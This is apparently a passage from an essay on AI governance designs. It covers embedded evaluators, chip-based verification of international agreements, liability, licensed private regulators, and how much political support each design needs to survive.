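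Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so outsiders can compare one agreement with the next and a later retreat is easier to notice. But the evaluators cannot stop a release, and the company can let the arrangement lapse when competition intensifies. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may also come to share the staff's views, as Kwak described among bank regulators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

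### Checking the chips

Two countries that agreed to limit AI development would each want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using the chips as evidence, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

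Inspectors could keep costs down by checking a random sample of the chips a developer declares. If the developer used 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run and each of those chips held evidence of it, inspectors who checked 60 declared chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance would be zero if the developer used only undeclared chips for the run.

A simpler method checks where a chip is. A server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. This could reveal smuggled chips, but not what people use them for.

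*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. Under some conditions, current chips can prove what software they are running, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for verifying location. Neither is a working inspection system between rival states, whose engineers could open a chip and tamper with it.

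The same tools could harm the people they are supposed to protect. Monitoring can expose trade secrets and users' conversations, so researchers are looking for ways to prove a narrow fact, such as the size of a training run, without revealing anything else. Chips that their maker can switch off remotely would give one company or government control over hospitals and businesses abroad that rely on them, and would attract hackers. In July 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chips it sold to China. Nvidia replied that its chips do not have "kill switches" and should not have them. A system would be easier to accept if both sides helped to design it and it could report on chips but not disable them.

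Chip checks would block jurisdictional arbitrage better than the other designs, since moving a data centre does not hide its chips. They would also reassure each country that its rival was not racing, which makes restraint more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, countries in the agreement could penalise a country outside it by refusing to sell it those chips, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-damaging chemicals. That threat weakens as China learns to make its own advanced chips. The checks also become less effective as better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

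### How much political support each design needs

| | Who can repeal it? | Who gains from defending it? | How soon would others see a breach? | Can the penalty exceed the gain? | What if a major country stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | The firms or states that signed | Careful firms that fear careless rivals | At the next test or inspection | Only with a large bond | The agreement may never take effect |
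| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, while higher courts can narrow it | Victims, their lawyers and perhaps insurers | After harm, unless an insurer looks earlier | Yes, if the firm can pay or has insurance | It still covers foreign firms with local sales |
| Licensed private regulators | The legislature | The regulators and firms that have already complied | During regular testing | Yes, if the developer can lose the right to sell | It covers products sold locally, but not secret projects abroad |
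| Many hands | The company for evaluators, the legislature for legal rights | Employees, evaluators and lawyers | Perhaps within days, if an insider speaks | Only if a court or regulator acts on the information | Insiders there may have no protection |
| Chip checks | The governments that agreed to them | Countries that fear a rival's secret progress | Within weeks, on declared chips | Yes, if losing access to chips would hurt enough | They fail if that country can make enough chips itself |

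Every design in the table needs somebody with political power to adopt it and leave it in place. A critic could say that this defeats the purpose, because a government with the will to resist competitive pressure would need only ordinary regulation. A government without that will would not adopt a stronger design, or would repeal it when an election or a trade dispute made it inconvenient. The critic can point to California, where legislators removed the audit duty from SB 53 and left it out of SB 813.

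The objection is right about adoption, but once adopted, the designs need very different amounts of support. Suppose an evaluation programme must be renewed every year and has a 90% chance each time. It would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. A liability law that stays in force unless opponents assemble a majority to repeal it would have a 74% chance of lasting that long, if they had a 3% chance of succeeding each year. OpenAI's evaluation pilots are like the programme, since each ends within months unless the company extends it. Liability for ordinary harm is like the law, because a victim can go to court without the support of an agency or a minister.

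This advantage is smaller for catastrophic risk. Weil's punitive damages need new law or an unusually bold court, so their supporters would first have to win the kind of political fight that the design is meant to avoid later. Opponents will also fight harder to block a rule they expect to last. And a bargain that looks like a safety measure can remove liability, as the first version of SB 813 would have done for certified models.

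Combining designs can make up for some of their weaknesses. Heavy damages give a company a reason to hide near misses, but its employees have a reason to report them if they are rewarded for doing so. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation could become much harder to remove if insurers refused to cover developers that don't use them. Chip checks could extend a domestic rule to a rival country, although no combination helps much if that country refuses inspection and makes its own chips.

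A design can also create its own supporters, as airline deregulation did. Under Newsom's September order, California must publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. Companies that invest in meeting those requirements will have a commercial reason to support the compulsory testing in the November report, so a well-organised industry would be lobbying for a protection that the public wants. The same companies may be less keen to let state officials assign their work, because those with the best relationships with developers could lose the most business.
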